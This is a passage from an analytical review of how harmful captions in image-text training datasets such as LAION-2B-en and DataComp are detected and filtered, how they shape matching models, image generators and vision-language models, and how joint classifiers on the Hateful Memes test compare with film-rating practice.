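The LlavaGuard model checked the images against nine categories, including hate, violence, weapons and self-harm as well as sex and nudity. It flagged 7,600 images and generated a written explanation for each. A language model, Command R+, then checked LlavaGuard's output and confirmed 7,111 of the flags. For the captions, the study used Toxic-BERT, a text classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled for threats, obscenity and identity-based hate. It flagged 892 captions with a confidence above 80%.

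The researchers removed every pair that had a flagged image or a flagged caption, 7,531 in all. Since 7,111 and 892 add up to 8,003, both checks must have flagged the same 472 pairs:

| Flagged by | Pairs | Share of those removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image check only | 6,639 | 88% |
| Both checks | 472 | 6% |
| Caption check only | 420 | 6% |

An image-only filter would have left 420 of the 892 toxic captions in the data, or 47%. This is lower than the 56% to 69% for LAION-2B-en, perhaps because LlavaGuard looks for hate and violence as well as nudity. The comparison is rough because the studies used different detectors and thresholds. As in LAION-2B-en, flagged images were more likely to have toxic captions. Toxic-BERT flagged the captions of 6.6% of the flagged images and 0.08% of the others.

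According to the same table, the image check alone would have caught 94% of the pairs that the researchers removed, and the caption check alone would have caught 12%. A developer who wants to reduce the number of harmful pairs with the least effort should therefore start with the images. But the image check would have caught only about half of the pairs that the caption check caught, which matters if the developer is worried about what a model learns from the text.

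Kanjula and colleagues call all 7,531 "toxic images", although 420 had passed the image check. They left human verification of the results to future work, so the number of false alarms is unknown here too. One person could have read all 892 flagged captions in an afternoon.

### Newer audits of captions

More recent research on captions has mostly been about other questions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find nearly 200 million people in the dataset's images and label their apparent gender and ethnicity, then compared the labels with the alt-text. When a caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, the image was 57% more likely than usual to show men. People labelled Middle Eastern appeared with these words about three times as often as expected, people labelled Black about one and a half times as often, and people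 labelled White 22% less often.

Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for people labelled Middle Eastern. The software's ethnicity labels are uncertain, since two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the software.

This problem differs from hate speech. A caption that reports an arrest may be accurate and politely worded, and neither an image filter nor a hate-speech classifier would be expected to remove it. The harm, if there is any, comes from millions of such captions together. Tone is also a poor guide to abuse. The captions for women were more positive on average, yet women were the targets of the worst captions that Birhane and colleagues describe. A caption can also treat a woman as a sexual object using only complimentary words.

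Other developers are replacing alt-text with model-written captions, as MONET's makers did, but the new text can still be harmful. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a large public collection of such captions and tools for auditing others. The captions are released exactly as the model generated them, and anyone who trains on them has to do the safety and NSFW filtering.

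## What harmful captions do to a model and what dialogue does to a viewer

An image-only filter may leave millions of hateful captions in LAION-2B-en, but they make up only about a quarter of one percent of the data. Whether such a small share can matter depends on how a model uses captions, and matching models, image generators and vision-language models each use them differently.

### Three ways of learning from a caption

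A matching model such as CLIP trains on batches of pairs. As Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, training makes each image more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other captions in the batch. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

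$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, typically about 0.01 by the end of training, magnifies small differences in similarity. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when every image matches its own caption much better than the others. (The full loss includes the same calculation with images and captions exchanged.)

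The formula doesn't account for whether a caption is true or decent. If someone has labelled a photograph of a family at a market with an ethnic slur, the model can reduce its loss on that pair only by moving the photograph's embedding closer to the slur's or further from those of the other captions.

Suppose that a dataset of a billion pairs includes a million ordinary photographs of people from one ethnic group. A slur for the group appears in 2,000 captions, 1,500 of them beside these photographs. An image-only filter would keep them all. The slur accompanies 0.15% of the group's photographs but only 0.0002% of images in general, so it is 750 times as common beside the group. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the slur as the whole caption. A matching model that minimised its loss perfectly would then give the slur and these photographs the score

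$$\frac{s}{\tau}=\log\frac{P(\text{slur}\mid\text{group})}{P(\text{slur})}+c=\log 750+c\approx 6.6+c$$

where $c$ is the same for every pair. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the slur would be about 0.066 more similar to the group's photographs than a word with no connection to the group. LAION's matching thresholds for its two English datasets differed by only 0.02, so this is a large gap. The slur's rarity has no effect on it, because the formula compares two rates and both are low.

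An image generator learns in the other direction. The usual kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. In training, software adds noise $\epsilon$ to a real image to produce a noisy version $x_t$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to estimate the noise from the noisy image, the step number $t$ and the caption $y$:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\rVert^2$$

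The generator takes the caption as input and never has to produce it. In the example, three-quarters of the images captioned with the slur show the group, so a user who typed the slur would get a picture of the group about three times in four. Other users would probably notice nothing.

A sexual caption beside an ordinary photograph, taken alone, teaches the generator to produce ordinary pictures from sexual prompts. But the same words probably also accompany explicit images elsewhere in the data. If the ordinary photographs mostly show women of one nationality, the generator may learn to make the people in its explicit pictures look like them.

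A vision-language model trained on captions has to produce the text itself. If it exactly reproduced the frequencies in the example, it would use the slur to describe one in 667 photographs of the group.

Now suppose that a text filter finds and removes nine in ten of the captions with the slur, wherever they appear:

| Type of model | What it learns from these pairs | Before the text filter | After the text filter |
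|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | How much more common the slur is beside the group than in general | 750 times | 750 times |
| Image generator | How often images captioned with the slur show the group | 75% | 75% |
| Vision-language model | How often the group's photographs have the slur as a caption | 0.15% | 0.015% |

In theory, only the vision-language model benefits. In practice, the other two models would have 200 examples instead of 2,000 and might learn the association less well. Real captions are also longer than one word, and no model learns its data perfectly.

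### Evidence that models follow the frequencies

Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely models follow their training data, using 2,261 social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated how often LAION-400M images with that word in the caption showed women rather than men. They then measured how much more strongly CLIP models trained on that dataset associated the word with pictures of women than of men. A linear relationship with the data explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's bias, depending on the test photographs. For two versions of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of LAION-5B, it explained 63% and 64%.

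This is good evidence that a model learns which people appear beside which words, but it is a correlation and cannot show what would happen if someone changed the captions and kept the pictures. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared beside people who were not white.

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that such associations also affect what people find when they search with a matching model, though it does not claim to have fully established the cause.

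### The Chicago Face Dataset tests

The best-known test of how LAION's data affects a model comes from the 2023 audit in which Birhane and colleagues measured the Hate Content Rate. They compared three CLIP-type models of the same design and size. OpenAI trained one on 400 million private image-text pairs, and the other two were trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en.

The test photographs came from the Chicago Face Dataset. Its 597 people consented to take part, received payment and stated their own race and gender. They all wear the same grey T-shirt against a white background, and the audit used only their neutral expressions. Each model compared every face with eight texts of the form "a photo of a ...", ending in "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The last seven came from OpenAI's own test of CLIP. If $c_k$ is the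 similarity between a face and text $k$, the score for that text is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{100c_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8}e^{100c_j}}$$

The eight scores add up to 1, and the text with the highest score becomes the label. The last column below gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects.

| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" | ImageNet accuracy |
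|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% | 75.3% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% | 73.9% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% | 75.4% |

The model trained on the larger LAION dataset was slightly better at recognising objects than the one trained on the smaller dataset, but it was more than five times as likely to label a Black man a criminal. Someone choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the model that made this error more often.

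The change in labels exaggerates the change in the model, though. The formula multiplies similarities by 100, so small shifts can change which label wins. Black men's average score for "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65. For a single face, a rise of that size requires the similarity to "criminal" to increase by only about 0.02 relative to the other labels. The models also had to choose one of eight labels. Seven were insulting, and the eighth, "human being", is an unusual caption for a portrait. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a synonym for "human being", another phrasing or a different model could reverse the results. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on 14 models, did find the opposite trend in the smaller ones.

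Even a robust result would not show that captions were to blame, because the two LAION datasets also differ in their images, size and matching threshold. Judging by the model file names, the LAION-2B-en model also trained on more examples, about 32 billion counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the LAION-400M model.

Hateful captions are especially unlikely to explain the whole change, because their rate was only 15% higher in the larger dataset. Ordinary news captions about arrests could teach a model to associate Black men with crime without containing any hate speech.

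*DataComp* ran a similar test on its own models, which labeled at most 0.1% of faces in any group as non-human. But it had blurred the faces in the training images, so the result may be weak evidence about the captions.

Comparisons of many more models have mixed results. Ghate and colleagues examined how strongly 131 CLIP models associated social groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted this bias, but dataset size did not. Models trained on datasets filtered for better performance tended to be more biased, and those trained on the DFN family of datasets were the most biased. Models trained on the reference dataset, Conceptual 12M, were the least biased. Its makers had replaced people's names in the captions with the word "person", which Ghate and colleagues suggest may have helped. This is the closest any of these comparisons comes to testing the effect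 of captions, but Conceptual 12M is also much smaller than most of the other datasets and contains different images.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models and took a more favourable view of filtering. They measured each model's accuracy on the subgroup it handled worst, such as blond men in a test of hair colour. Larger datasets and careful selection were both associated with better results. A DFN dataset had the best result in the hair-colour test.

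The two studies are compatible, because a model can recognise blond men reliably and still associate an ethnic group with unpleasant things. Neither study used slurs, and the makers of these datasets had filtered them mainly for quality rather than harm.

### Experiments that change the training data

To separate these causes, someone has to train the same model several times and change only the data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this for unsafe images in *No Safe Dose*. They trained an image generator on about eight million synthetic images, varied the share that the LlavaGuard model judged unsafe, and gave each version 10,000 prompts. Nine thousand of the prompts were adversarial, meaning that they tried to elicit unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard then judged the output:

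| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Safe prompts only | Adversarial prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Unsafe training images made the generator more likely to produce unsafe pictures on request and had no measurable effect for anyone else. Including the 1.2% of training images that LlavaGuard considered unsafe raised the unsafe share of the output by only four percentage points, from 16.6% to 20.6%. Without those images, the generator apparently produced unsafe pictures by combining harmless elements. Friedrich and colleagues describe the difference between 1.2% in the data and 20.6% in the output as a 17-fold amplification, but that comparison doesn't subtract the 16.6% produced without the unsafe images.

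The experiment tested an image-only filter. Removing an unsafe image also removed its caption, and the experiment did not pair hateful captions with ordinary pictures. Two of its results are still relevant to captions.

26.2% of a model's output was unsafe when its training data included 96,000 unsafe images in a million, but only 20.6% was when the same 96,000 were among eight million. If captions work the same way, the share of hateful captions in a dataset matters more than their number. LAION-2B-en contains more than six times as many hateful captions as LAION-400M, but the share is only slightly higher.

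The effect also depended on the kind of content. Nudity and sexual content in the output rose steadily with the share of unsafe training images, whereas hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a generator must be trained on images of nudity to produce it, while whether a scene is hateful depends more on context, which may come from the text encoder. This component turns a prompt into numbers and had already been trained on other data. When the researchers switched to SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings, unsafe output from the model trained on the cleanest dataset fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. A developer could therefore clean every caption in a dataset and still end up with harmful associations from the encoder.

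No published experiment seems to have trained two models on the same images, one with harmful captions and one without. Kanjula and colleagues cleaned LLaVA's training set but did not train a model on the result. Such an experiment is technically feasible, since *i1* (2026) describes training a generator on one set of images with several sets of captions, and *Precision or Recall?* (2024) does much the same to test whether captions should be accurate or complete. Both were concerned with the quality of the generated images. Friedrich and colleagues mention another experiment, by Brack and others, that changed the gender balance in training captions.

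A test of harmful captions could use the same method. A researcher would take ordinary photographs with captions that people had confirmed were abusive, replace the captions with neutral ones in one copy of the dataset, and train all three types of model on both copies. Machine-written captions would also be worth including, because *TextTeacher* (2026) warns that their biases may pass into a vision model and be hard to detect there.

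### When toxic data helps

Removing every harmful caption might also make a model worse at detecting harmful text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at detecting toxic text, but they also wrote more of it.

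The researchers then corrected the models with a technique that finds the internal activity associated with toxicity and shifts it as the model writes. After correction, models trained on some 4chan data were less toxic than models trained on none, although the benefit shrank with too much 4chan data. Li and colleagues think that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. They measured how clearly the models represented toxicity by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with the most 4chan data, a small but statistically significant difference.

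These models handled only text, so the result may not carry over to image-text pairs. There are two reasons to doubt that it would justify keeping hateful captions. First, a 4chan post usually sits among other abuse, which may help a model treat abuse as a distinct kind of text. A slur paired with a family photograph lacks that context and mainly teaches the model to associate the slur with the family. Second, the benefit depended on a correction after training, which developers often omit when they use models that match images with text.

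Still, the filters seem to need some of this knowledge. LAION's NSFW classifier and Q16 both rely on CLIP, which presumably learned what pornography and racist symbols look like from web data that contained them. A model trained without such material might make a poor filter. Developers could meet that need with a small, labelled collection of harmful pairs instead of leaving an unknown number in the main dataset.

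### Words inside the picture

Image generators can now draw legible writing, so harmful text can also appear inside the images they produce. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues asked four generators for pictures containing insults, slurs and sexual terms, and all four produced them. The researchers then tried to detect the offensive images with two filters for unsafe pictures, including the one supplied with Stable Diffusion. They also tried using software to read the words in each image and pass them to Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text.

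| Generator | First picture filter | Stable Diffusion's filter | Reading the words, then classifying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

The picture filters missed more than half of the offensive words in images from every generator. Stable Diffusion's filter did better than the other, probably because it relies on CLIP, which can connect some writing with its meaning. Reading the words in the images worked best, but it failed when the generator misspelled a word that a person would still recognise. The BBFC deals with the same problem by treating "a-hole" as the full word.

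Checking the prompt would have caught every word on the researchers' list, but it would not catch words that become offensive only in a particular picture. "Penetrating", for example, is harmless on a poster about computer security but may be offensive on another poster. Anyone who runs a generator on their own computer can also switch off such checks.

Methods that change the generator itself did little better, because they damaged harmless writing almost as much as offensive writing. One method, AURA, weakens the parts of a network that respond to toxic language. When Kumar and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3, their measure of spelling errors rose from 1.0 to 3.6 for offensive words and from 1.7 to 3.9 for harmless ones. The researchers propose retraining only the layers that draw text, using pairs of images that differ in a single word.

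The researchers asked for the offensive words, so their results do not show how often a generator adds such words unprompted, or whether it learned to do so from captions. The results do show that an image filter can miss words in the image itself, a problem silent-film censors did not have because they could read the printed titles.

Training data has the same problem. The "don like nancy" slogan is in the caption and presumably also on the T-shirt, and SlidePlayer's alt-text seems to repeat the words on its slides. In such cases, a caption filter can catch what the image filter missed. If the caption leaves out the offensive words, only a check that reads the text in the image will find them.

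### Harm before anyone trains a model

A harmful caption can also hurt people without influencing any model's training. The pornography that Birhane and colleagues found through LAION-400M's search page in 2021 included scenes of rape and doctored pictures of female celebrities. The women in those pictures had grounds for complaint as soon as the search page went online.

Captions pose a particular problem for the people they name, because LAION distributes the text of the captions but only the web addresses of the images. When Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, they could recover about 91% of the pairs because the other images were no longer available. If a website deletes a photograph of a woman along with an obscene or false caption about her, the caption remains in every copy of the dataset even though later downloads no longer include the photograph.

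Accurate captions can also do harm by revealing private facts. Girrbach and colleagues cite work by Hong and others that found sensitive personal information in DataComp's CommonPool.

### The viewer and the model compared

Film ratings exist mainly for the audience's benefit and offer little to someone whom a film insults. That is one of several differences between watching a film and training on image-text pairs:

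| | A person watching a film | A model training on image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Words and pictures | A slur is audible whatever the picture shows | A caption affects training whatever score its image received |
| Context | A whole story | One image and, in LAION-2B-en, an average of 67 characters |
| Amount | One line can offend, or a child can repeat it | An association usually needs many examples |
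| Attitude to the words | The viewer knows that a character is speaking | The loss treats every caption as the right text for its image |
| People at risk | Mainly the viewer | Later users, and people whom the captions or the model describe |
| Usual result of screening | A label | Deletion |

The comparison is strongest on the first row because, in both cases, a picture check cannot assess a separate stream of words. It also holds for content that exists mainly in words, such as swearing and slurs. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, hate was among the categories least affected by removing unsafe images.

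Captions and film dialogue differ most in the context around them. The BBFC could give *Hidden Figures* a PG because the film condemns the racist terms its characters use. A 67-character caption leaves hardly any room to condemn the terms it contains, and the contrastive loss would not distinguish quoting a slur from using one unless the surrounding words made the difference clear. This is a reason to treat captions more strictly than dialogue.

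Mistaken deletions also do less harm in a dataset than in a film. Cutting a justified slur damages *Hidden Figures*, but losing one image-text pair out of two billion makes no noticeable difference to a model. Friedrich and colleagues removed all 96,000 images that LlavaGuard judged unsafe and found no measurable loss of quality in the generator's pictures. Dataset builders can therefore accept many more false alarms than a rating body can, as long as these do not fall mainly on one group. For example, deleting every caption containing "lesbian" would remove little of the data but much of what a model could learn about lesbians.

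Viewers and models differ less than they first appear to, both in how repetition affects them and in how passively they learn. One aggressive use of the c-word can matter to a 12-year-old in the cinema, while one abusive caption probably has no detectable effect on a model, which is a reason to treat captions less strictly. But viewers also learn from repetition. Collins and colleagues studied how much sexual content teenagers watched, and the BBFC considers how often a word occurs. Models are not necessarily passive either, since Li and colleagues found that exposure to abuse made theirs better at recognising it.

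The evidence of harm is weak on both sides. For viewers, Taylor's experiment showed that sexual talk alone could shift students' attitudes. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment for captions, although it would be much easier to run. A researcher can train the same model twice from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person, and doesn't need the parental consent that a study of teenagers would.

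A rating also leaves the choice to the viewer. A parent who reads "very strong language" can decide against the film or watch it first. Filtering a dataset takes that decision away from everyone who uses it later. LAION's published scores let only developers decide for themselves. Someone who types a word into a search engine built on the finished model can't know which captions the model was trained on.

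## Filtering the text, and judging image and text together

Some developers screened captions for harm several years before LAION-5B. Google built Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3.3 million image-text pairs for training software to describe pictures, from more than five billion images on about a billion English web pages. Its researchers checked both the images and their alt-text for pornography and profanity (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018, *Conceptual Captions*).

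The image check came first and kept only JPEG files that were more than 400 pixels in each direction and no more than twice as long as they were wide. It also dropped any image that a detector flagged for pornography or profanity. More than 65% of the candidates failed. The text check let through only about 3% of the remaining candidates. It had its own detectors for pornography and profanity, and it also rejected text without a noun, a preposition or a word such as "the", text that repeated itself, text with a very positive or very negative tone, and text containing any word that appeared fewer than five times in English Wikipedia. Software then labelled the contents of each image and kept a pair only if at least one label matched a word in the text. Only 0.2% of the original candidates passed all three checks.

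Sharma and colleagues do not report how many pairs failed the harm detectors and how many failed the grammar rules. The grammar rules may have removed a lot of abusive text by accident, since a string of obscene search terms rarely includes a preposition. The rules also removed harmless text, such as the caption "Ferrari dice".

*Conceptual 12M* (2021) reports that the next version dropped the rules on prepositions, capital letters and varied vocabulary to make the dataset larger, but still excluded images that a pornography detector flagged.

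### What DataComp's two filters removed

*DataComp* describes a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. Its makers downloaded about 16.8 billion pairs and scored the captions with a multilingual version of the text classifier Detoxify, which gives a separate score between 0 and 1 in each of seven categories. They discarded a pair if any of the seven scores exceeded 0.1. Results for a million captions show how much depends on that threshold:

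| Category | Captions scoring above 0.01 | Captions scoring above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Obscene | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Identity attack | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Insult | 35.0% | 1.4% |
| Threat | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Sexually explicit | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A threshold of 0.01 would have discarded at least 35.0% of the captions, because that share exceeded it for insults alone. At 0.1, between 3.6% and 7.3% of captions would have been flagged in at least one category. The share would be 3.6% if every flagged caption was flagged as toxic, and 7.3% if no caption was flagged in more than one category.

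The makers had no captions already labelled by people, so they chose a cutoff of 0.1 after reading samples. They admit that Detoxify struggled with innuendo, acronyms and multilingual text, and that some explicit captions still scored below 0.1. Hong and colleagues later confirmed this when they found 211 such captions in the collection's smallest version.

To filter the images, the makers retrained LAION's NSFW classifier with a slightly different design. It got 97.4% of the test images right, compared with 96.1% for the original. They also lowered the threshold from LAION's 0.5 to 0.1. In a sample of 40,000 images, the retrained classifier flagged 14.4% at this threshold, while Google's commercial detector classed only 3.5% as likely to be sexually explicit. Google's detector would therefore have passed at least three-quarters of the flagged images.

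Together, the two filters removed about 19% of the pairs. If the image filter flagged 14.4% of the whole collection, as it did in the sample, the text filter removed about another 4.6%, or roughly 770 million pairs whose images had passed. That share is about twenty times the rate of hateful captions that Birhane and colleagues found beside passing images in LAION-2B-en. Detoxify covers more kinds of speech, including sexual text, but its threshold was so low that a large part of the 770 million was probably harmless.

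### Misses and false alarms under a union rule

Discarding a pair if either filter flags it is a union rule, like the one that MONET's makers applied to their three image detectors. Let $m_I$ and $m_T$ be the shares of harmful images and harmful captions that the two filters miss, and let $a_I$ and $a_T$ be the shares of harmless ones that they wrongly flag. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the probability $M$ of missing a pair that is harmful in both channels and the probability $A$ of losing a harmless pair are

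$$M=m_I m_T,\qquad A=1-(1-a_I)(1-a_T)$$

The very small product $m_I m_T$ makes the rule look better than it is, because most harmful pairs seem to be harmful in only one channel. For example, only 6% of the pairs that Kanjula and colleagues removed from LLaVA's training data were flagged by both checks.

Suppose that the image filter misses 5% of harmful images, the text filter misses 10% of harmful captions, and each wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A collection of a million pairs includes 15,000 harmful ones:

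| Type of harmful pair | Number in the collection | Left by the image filter alone | Left by both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful image, harmless caption | 10,000 | 500 | 490 |
| Harmless image, harmful caption | 4,000 | 3,920 | 392 |
| Harmful image, harmful caption | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15,000** | **4,470** | **887** |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing pairs with a harmful caption and a harmless image. Where only the image is harmful, the text filter removes just ten more pairs, because it misjudges their harmless captions. The number of harmless pairs removed rises from 19,700 to about 39,000, which is 73% of everything the two filters remove.

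The two filters' decisions are correlated. In the LLaVA data, 472 pairs had both an image flag and a caption flag, compared with about 11 expected if the flags were unrelated. Much of this overlap probably comes from the data, since explicit pictures tend to have explicit captions.

A weakness that both filters share is more serious. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$M=m_I m_T+\rho\sqrt{m_I(1-m_I)\,m_T(1-m_T)}$$

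With the example's miss rates and a modest correlation of 0.3, $M$ rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Filters trained mainly on English-language websites could easily share a weakness, such as trouble detecting pornography from a Bengali site.

### Harmless parts that are hateful together

Better filters of this kind would still pass a pair whose image and text are harmless separately but hateful together. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* with "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk and "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed. These examples are mean rather than hateful because the researchers, who worked at Facebook, did not want to print real hate speech.

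Adding up the scores of separate filters does not solve the problem. Suppose that a program gives every image a score $f$ and every text a score $g$, and flags a meme if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. To catch both memes, it needs

$$f(\text{skunk})+g(\text{smell})>t,\qquad f(\text{tumbleweed})+g(\text{love})>t$$

Swapping the two sentences produces memes that are odd but, let us assume, harmless. The program should pass them:

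$$f(\text{skunk})+g(\text{love})\le t,\qquad f(\text{tumbleweed})+g(\text{smell})\le t$$

The first two totals add up to more than $2t$ and the other two add up to at most $2t$, but both sums contain the same four scores. No scores can meet all four conditions, so the program has to consider image and text together.

Kiela and colleagues built their test around this difficulty. They collected more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and reduced them to 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators removed memes that were not in English or that contained nudity, calls to violence or other banned material. The researchers removed those with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. This left about 46,000 candidates. The annotators remade memes with stock photographs that preserved the original meaning, and other annotators rated how hateful the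 new versions were.

For the hateful memes, they then looked for "benign confounders", small changes to the picture or the text that made the meme harmless. They could replace the skunk with roses, or change the text to "skunks have a very particular smell". A classifier that had only learned to associate skunks with hateful memes would wrongly flag the second version. Each of the 10,000 memes in the finished set took an average of 27 minutes' work, or about 4,500 hours in total.

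Half of the test memes are hateful, and four-fifths of those are hateful only when the image and text are combined. When either is hateful by itself, it is almost always the text, so an image-only filter would do badly even on these easier memes.

### Results from 2020 to 2026

Researchers still use the Hateful Memes test, so its results show how far joint classifiers have come since 2020. Later results appear in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), and *Learn Before You Judge* (2026).

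| Classifier | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52.7% | Kiela and colleagues |
| Text only | 62.8% | Kiela and colleagues |
| Average of an image score and a text score | 63.2% | Kiela and colleagues |
| Best joint model of 2020 | 69.5% | Kiela and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 65.0% | Mei and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, without special training | 74.1% | Kmainasi and colleagues |
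| Qwen3-VL, trained for the task | 82.0% | Kmainasi and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL, trained for the task | 82.1% | Mei and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained for the task | 83.5% | *Learn Before You Judge* |
| People with a few hours' training | 84.7% | Kiela and colleagues |

The best models are now nearly as accurate as the human raters, who were not experts and often disagreed. The comparison is rough, because Kmainasi and colleagues used a larger test set in which only 37.5% of the memes were hateful. Their best image-only classifier scored 63% and their best text-only classifier 64%, while a program that labelled every meme as not hateful would score 62.5%. Six years of progress have therefore hardly helped classifiers that use only the image or only the text.

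This test was designed to defeat such classifiers, though, and they do better on other collections. *MemeLogos* (2026) reports results on MemeMind, another set of harmful and harmless memes. An image-only version of CLIP got 80.3% right and a text-only version 74.1%. A simple combination of the two got 80.8%, about half a percentage point better than the image alone. The image-only version may also have read some of the words, since memes usually have them printed on the picture and CLIP can read some writing.

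Images with alt-text are probably less prone to hateful combinations than memes are. Someone who makes a meme chooses words to contrast with the picture, while a shop owner writes alt-text to describe a product or rank higher in search results. But datasets such as LAION's include memes, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the datasets' image-text pairs are hateful only in combination.

### How a vision-language model judges a pair

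A vision-language model converts an image into lists of numbers and processes them in the same sequence as the words. Each layer can combine information from the image and the words, so the model's representation of "smell" can depend on whether the picture shows a skunk or roses. The developer then asks the model whether the image and text together are hateful. Mei and colleagues instead feed the model's final internal representation into a small classifier, which they train to place memes with the same label close together.

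Training for the task makes a large difference. In *Learn Before You Judge*, the Qwen2.5-VL model scored 63.4% before any training on memes and 75.6% after training on labelled examples. It reached 83.5% with a three-step method. The researchers first trained the model to explain the text, the picture and their joint meaning, using background facts from Wikipedia. They then trained it to give a plain yes or no, and finally trained it further on the memes it was least certain about.

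Written rules also help. *ExPO-HM* (2025) describes training a model with a policy manual that defines the types of attack and the groups at risk. Adding the manual raised the model's score for identifying the type of attack from 61.2 to 70.8 out of 100, but its score for deciding whether a meme was hateful rose only from 74.5 to 75.8. Further changes to the training raised the second score to 81.1.

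*MemeLogos* takes the rules from past decisions instead. Software groups similar memes, writes a general rule for each group, and retrieves up to three rules that favour a harmful verdict and three that favour a harmless one. The model then weighs both sets. This raised one small model's accuracy on MemeMind from 73.2% to 87.0% without retraining, and to 89.5% when the model was trained to use the rules. The rules favouring a harmless verdict work similarly to the BBFC's attention to context, since they give the model reasons to pass something that looks bad at first.

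General-purpose models do less well without such help. In *MemeLogos*, 87% of the memes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged were harmful, but it found only 57% of the harmful ones. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 354 memes from another collection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 78.8% right, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 61.8%. Newer models may do better.

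Some of the failures come from reading a meme too literally. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a model that perfectly described a meme about a "family trip in Mexico" but missed its cruel irony. Commercial services may also refuse to process harmful memes. *ExPO-HM* reports that, in attempts to test closed models such as OpenAI's o-series, the server blocked more than 30% of requests because the memes were harmful.

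### When harmful pairs are rare

About half the memes in these tests are harmful, whereas only 0.24% of the captions beside passing images in LAION-2B-en counted as hateful. The difference matters a great deal for a classifier that wrongly flags even a few harmless pairs. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) gives the full results of a joint classifier for Arabic memes, which missed 44 of 148 hateful memes and wrongly flagged 59 of 352 harmless ones. The same rates for the MemeMind classifiers follow from their published accuracy, precision and recall. Applied to a million pairs of which 2,400 are hateful, the three would produce roughly these results:

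| Classifier | Harmful memes found in its test | Harmless memes wrongly flagged in its test | Hateful pairs found, out of 2,400 | Harmless pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 57% | 6.5% | 1,380 | 65,000 |
| *MemeLogos*, with training | 89% | 10% | 2,140 | 102,000 |
| Arabic classifier | 70% | 17% | 1,690 | 167,000 |

In every case, at least 97% of the flagged pairs would be harmless. Some of the harmless memes in these tests are deliberately difficult, so the classifiers would presumably make fewer mistakes with ordinary product photographs. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 harmless pairs, several times the number of hateful pairs.

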